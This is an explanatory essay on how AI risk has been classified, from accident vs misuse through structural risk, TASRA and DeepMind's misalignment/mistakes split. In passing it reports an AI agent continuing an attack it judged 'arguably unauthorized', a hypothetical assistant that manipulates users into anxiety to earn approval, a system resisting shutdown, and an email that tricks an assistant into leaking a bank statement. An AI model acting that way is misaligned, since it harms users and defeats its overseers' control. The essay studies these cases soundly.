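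Verification and control have almost no place in this scheme. Amodei and colleagues praise a project that formally verified the US aircraft collision avoidance system, but add that such proofs are often not feasible for modern machine learning. They mention a system that stops people from shutting it down only in a parenthesis, where they call this "an interesting problem in its own right".

Amodei and colleagues excluded both security and what they called abuse from accidents. A footnote distinguishes attacks on a legitimate system (security) from attacks by a system that an adversary controls (abuse). A criminal who fools a face recognition program is an example of the first, and a criminal who trains a "smart hacker" program to break into websites is an example of the second. The priorities document had discussed both kinds of attack under security. The only work Amodei and colleagues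 cite on abuse is the July 2015 open letter on autonomous weapons.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" cites the priorities document for covering other topics "in addition to a (briefer) discussion of AI-related accidents". The quoted phrase probably refers to the document's computer science part, which has most of the material on unintended behavior. Russell and colleagues, who wrote the document, had never called that part a discussion of accidents.

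Later critics thought the definition was too narrow because it places the fault in the design process. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matches three of the problems with real cases and looks for aspects of each that existing frameworks neglect. The Tempe crash would be a good case to study this way, because Uber's decision to put only one person in the car had nothing to do with an objective function.

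### The appeal of the word

People had used the word "accident" informally before. In 2012 Jaan Tallinn, who later funded the San Juan conference, said that in his pessimistic moments he felt more likely to die from an AI accident than from cancer or heart disease.

After 2016, some people in AI safety wanted colleagues to say "AI accidents" instead of "AI risk". They hoped the phrase would make listeners think of a badly designed machine rather than a malevolent one. It was also closer to how engineers talk, since they speak of bridges collapsing rather than "bridge risk". A skeptic who dismissed superintelligence could still agree that a car crash or a biased court algorithm was an accident worth preventing, and the two sides would then disagree only about how large accidents might get.

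Opponents thought the phrase would do more harm than good. To them, "accident" suggested a robot bumping into furniture, so a department that already worked on clumsy robots could relabel its research and collect money meant for something else. The word also suggested a departure from normal operation, whereas many people in the field feared a powerful system that would do enormous damage by pursuing its stated goal exactly as written. The vacuum cleaner is a small example, because it routinely dumps dirt in pursuit of its goal.

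Tegmark kept the older scheme in his popular book *Life 3.0* (2017). It applies the four headings, with validity renamed validation, to failures in fields such as spaceflight, finance and medicine. It covers laws and weapons separately, as the 2015 document did.

### Malicious use

In February 2018, Brundage, Avin and colleagues published the major report on misuse, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which drew on a workshop held in Oxford a year earlier. The 26 contributors included Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt from the accidents paper, Yampolskiy, and Heather Roff, who had commented on the priorities document. They defined malicious use loosely, as all practices "intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups, or a society".

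Brundage and colleagues considered both attackers who deploy AI and attackers who compromise someone else's AI. Their category of malicious use therefore reunited abuse and security, which Amodei and colleagues had separated. Their report sorted threats by target: digital security (computers), physical security (people and objects) and political security, which included surveillance, propaganda and repression. Their concern about political security was greatest in authoritarian states, where the lawful government may be responsible. Harm by an authorized user, which had one sentence in the magazine version of the priorities document, was now part of a main category.

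The report also explains why AI might change the number of attacks. A criminal who sends fraudulent emails has had to choose between quantity and quality. Suppose he can write 20 personal emails a day, of which 10% succeed, or send 10,000 identical ones, of which 0.01% succeed. He gets two victims a day by the first method and one by the second. If AI can write 10,000 personal emails that work as well as his own, he no longer has to choose, and he gets 1,000 victims a day. The actual increase would be smaller because recipients would grow more suspicious and filters would improve.

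Brundage and colleagues contrast their subject with AI safety, which they describe as concerned with unintended harm, and cite the priorities document as an example of that work. This fairly describes verification and validity but leaves out the document's section on security and its question about oppressors and terrorists.

The use of "accident" and "misuse" was not yet settled in 2018. "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence", published that year, calls algorithmic bias an "unintentional" form of misuse, although a biased program whose makers wanted a fair one fits the definition of an accident in the 2016 paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". The 2018 report also sets aside mass unemployment, conflicts that escalate because weapons act too fast, and a "race to the bottom" in which rival developers neglect safety. It describes these threats as real and urgent, but they can arise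 without malicious intent.

### Adding structure

A year later, in February 2019, Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe wrote that dividing AI risks into misuse and accidents had become "a prevailing approach in the field". Dafoe had contributed to the report on malicious use, which set aside threats much like the ones he and Zwetsloot now called structural.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe explain the difference between misuse and accident by asking whose behavior would have to change. If the risk is misuse, policymakers try to change a malicious person's motives or incentives, or deny that person access to the technology. If it is an accident, they try to make an engineer more patient, competent or cautious. Both approaches look for one person who could have greatly reduced the danger by acting differently. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that in many situations no such person exists. They compare these situations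 to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope is so steep than what set off the slide.

If ten companies are racing to release similar products, and each has an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster this year, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Making one company perfectly safe lowers that only to 37%. A regulation that relieves the pressure on all ten and cuts each company's chance to 2% lowers it to about 18%.

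Competition can push people into building AI unsafely, which is how Zwetsloot and Dafoe explain the Tempe crash. AI can in turn change the situation in which other people make decisions. Nuclear deterrence, for example, depends on each side knowing that it could strike back after an attack. If AI helped one country track another's missiles and submarines, the country being tracked might feel pressure to strike early in a crisis. A war could then begin without any AI system taking part in it, malfunctioning or being misused.

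Such cases are a good argument against treating accident and misuse as a complete list, but they help less in deciding what counts as structural, because incentives play some part in almost every harm. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, an essay co-written by the policy researcher Jess Whittlestone, therefore treats structure mainly as a perspective that can be applied to any risk, including an accident or a case of misuse. On this view, it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural, but one can ask how much changing incentives would reduce a particular risk compared with other measures.

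### What moved where

The table sorts the contents of the 2015 document under the two later labels. A dash means that the label does not normally apply.

| Priorities document | Accident | Misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Bugs, and learners that miss their design criteria | — |
| Validity | Wrong requirements, false assumptions, unexpected generalization | — |
| Security: attacks on AI | The system does what its builder never intended | The attacker means harm |
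| Security: attacks with AI | — | A criminal or a state uses AI as a weapon |
| Security: attacks from within | The system attacks without orders | — |
| Control | A remedy, such as an off switch | Sometimes a remedy, when an operator refuses an order |
| Law and ethics: oppressors and terrorists | — | The user means harm |

The labels "accident" and "misuse" divided the earlier category of security, which had covered both attacks on AI and attacks that use AI. They sort harms by intent, so an attack that uses AI is plainly misuse, while an attack on AI can be both misuse and an accident. For example, if a stranger's email tricks an AI assistant into sending him a bank statement, the stranger has misused the assistant, but the leak is an accident for the developer, who didn't intend it. The two labels suggest different responses, since the police can look for the sender and the developer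 can restrict what the assistant may send.

Control and verification lost their places as headings because they are remedies, while accident and misuse are causes. A list of causes has no obvious place for an off switch, so a reader could easily forget to ask whether anyone can still stop the system. A proof is a remedy for one type of accident, and in 2018 Brundage and colleagues also recommended formal verification as a defense against malicious use.

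The labels also changed who could use the list. A computer scientist can apply for money to work on verification, but nobody specializes in accidents as such. "Accident" and "misuse" suit a government official deciding whether a problem calls for engineering standards or the police.

### Influence and resemblance

The citations in these publications only partly support the idea, suggested by the order of publication, that the labels "accident" and "misuse" came from the four headings.

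| Work | Mention of the priorities document |
|---|---|
| Dietterich and Horvitz (2015) | Not in the reference list, though both men had commented on the document |
| Yampolskiy (2015) | Cited with the grants survey, for design mistakes |
| Amodei and colleagues (2016) | Cited with the open letter, as a briefer discussion of accidents |
| Brundage and colleagues (2018) | Cited as work on AI safety |
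| Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) | Not named in the text |

The document's influence is clearest in Yampolskiy, who uses its definitions to describe one of his own categories. Amodei and colleagues cite it in passing, as do Brundage and colleagues, but neither group presents its categories as a revision of it. A Future of Life Institute grant also supported part of Paul Christiano's work on the accidents paper.

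The list by Dietterich and Horvitz resembles the four headings most closely but does not cite them. They had read a draft of the research priorities and may have borrowed its structure. They may also have helped to shape it, or everyone involved may have drawn on the same background, since bugs, intruders, bad instructions and confused operators were familiar problems in computing long before 2015. The accident and misuse labels need not have come from a particular source either, since people already used both words about cars, drugs and guns.

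### Does "accident" excuse anyone?

In January 2023 the AI researcher David Krueger criticized this pair of labels in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, which concerns existential risk, the danger of human extinction or a comparable disaster. Krueger (2023) expects such a disaster to come from reckless or negligent use of AI by people willing to accept some danger to everyone in return for a large personal benefit. In his view, "accident" excuses these people by making the disaster sound unforeseeable, and "misuse" wrongly suggests that they wanted it, when almost nobody wants to destroy the world.

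Most of those who replied disputed what "accident" implies. John Wentworth associated industrial accidents with obvious risks that nobody had dealt with. Rohin Shah pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggests that no person or company was at fault. Steven Byrnes added the example of the Three Mile Island accident, for which a presidential commission assigned plenty of blame. Olivier Coutu, however, reported that road safety specialists were abandoning "accident" for roughly the reason Krueger gave.

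Krueger called Shah's point good, but still thought that talk of accidents leads people to believe developers only need to be more careful, when competition will keep pushing them to be less careful. He also clarified that he objected mainly to treating "accident" and "misuse" as the only options.

His argument is stronger on that narrower point, and Byrnes agreed with him. Byrnes imagined two countries each ordering an AI to win a war, and everyone dying in the crossfire. Each AI did what its designers intended, and neither government necessarily misused its AI.

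Some of the proposed replacements would create new problems. Rob Bensinger doubted that "recklessness" would work, because researchers who don't feel reckless would assume the warning was for someone else. Byrnes also needed a way to tell newcomers that he feared an AI killing people against its makers' wishes, since many assume the danger must come from makers who want it to kill.

Krueger calls the large majority of existential risk from AI structural and recommends *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* as a primer. That essay rejects the question of what proportion of the risk is structural, so it does not supply the definition his claim needs.

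Part of the disagreement disappears if intent and fault are separate questions. A comment on *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* lists five legal grades:

- intent, when somebody wants the harm;
- oblique intent, when they know it will happen as a side effect;
- recklessness, when they know it might happen;
- negligence, when they should have known it might happen;
- accident, when nobody could have expected them to know.

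The everyday contrast between accident and misuse separates intended harm, at the top of this list, from everything below it. Krueger is mostly concerned with the middle of the list. Uber knew that people jaywalked but tested software that made no allowance for it. That is somewhere around recklessness or negligence, yet Herzberg's death is an accident in the ordinary sense because nobody wanted it. "Accident" is a usable label for harm that nobody intended, as long as anyone who uses it also asks what the builders knew.

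### Sorting by accountability

Stuart Russell returned to the problem in *TASRA* (2023), written with the AI researcher Andrew Critch. They classify AI risks to whole societies by whose actions led to the risk, whether those people were united and whether they acted deliberately. They borrow the method of fault trees, in which safety engineers start from the disaster they want to avoid and repeatedly split its possible causes. If the branches at each split cover every possibility, every case belongs to a category.

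| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| 1. Diffusion of responsibility | Trading programs from many firms interact and stock prices collapse |
| 2. Bigger than expected | An advice chatbot becomes so popular that groups of friends quit their jobs together |
| 3. Worse than expected | An email assistant earns approval by making its users anxious |
| 4. Willful indifference | A company ignores staff who warn that its profitable software harms users |
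| 5. Criminal weaponization | Someone converts a delivery drone to carry explosives |
| 6. State weaponization | A government uses AI in war or against its own people |

The trading example is the real "flash crash" of 2010, when programs from several companies wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market in minutes. No one company was mainly responsible. The email assistant is fictional, and the example works like the vacuum cleaner one. Its developers reward the assistant whenever a user sends the message it suggests, and it learns that nervous users accept more suggestions.

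The classification separates several things that the accident label combines. Unexpectedly wide use of a product is type 2, a harmful product is type 3, and a company that didn't care is type 4, which is close to what Krueger had in mind. The ministry's drones are type 6. The 2015 document had no technical heading for a state that turns AI on its own people. The classification, which shares an author with that document, provides one.

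Critch and Russell do not mention the priorities document when they review earlier work. They do discuss Yampolskiy's table, but object that he assumes a system's creators share a single intention. In the flash crash, each firm had its own program and purpose, so there was no shared intention to classify.

TASRA concedes that completeness alone is worth little, since sorting disasters by whether they happen on a prime-numbered day of the month would also cover every case. Its own scheme has a practical weakness, because the difference between type 3 (harm worse than expected) and type 4 (willful indifference) depends on what a company knew. In the paper's story about an indifferent company, outside auditors cannot make sense of the company's software and find no fault. A firm that keeps poor records could make harm it knowingly allowed look unexpected.

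### The labels in 2025 and 2026

The three-part division is still used under other names. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio chaired, sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It classes loss of control as a malfunction, alongside unreliable output, and effects on jobs as a systemic risk.

The older word, "accident", is also still in use. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026) has a section on accidental catastrophe that cites Amodei and colleagues. It defines "accidental" as unintended and explains that the word does not imply randomness or the malfunction of every component. A system can carry out its task effectively and still have results its designers tried to avoid. This answers the old complaint that "accident" suggests a departure from normal operation, at least for readers who see the definition.

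Google DeepMind made a larger change in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), whose lead author was Rohin Shah. The paper divides risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, splitting what others call accidents between misalignment and mistakes. A misaligned system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, while a system that makes a mistake does not realize it is causing harm. Shah and his colleagues chose these categories because each needs different countermeasures. The categories were therefore based on remedies, which the usual labels had stopped reflecting after 2015.

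The distinction between misalignment and mistakes is useful for the break-ins of July 2026 and the months before. An OpenAI agent that called an attack "arguably unauthorized" and then continued looks misaligned, while a Claude model that thought a real company's computers were part of an exercise was at least partly mistaken. The distinction is harder to apply than the label "accident" because investigators have to establish what a system knew, and their main evidence is the reasoning the system wrote down.

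DeepMind's definition of misuse also has a gap. It covers a user who gets an AI system to cause harm against the developer's wishes. The definition applies if the interior ministry buys its drones from a company that would object. But if the ministry develops the drones itself, the developer doesn't object, so killing the protesters is not misuse in this sense.
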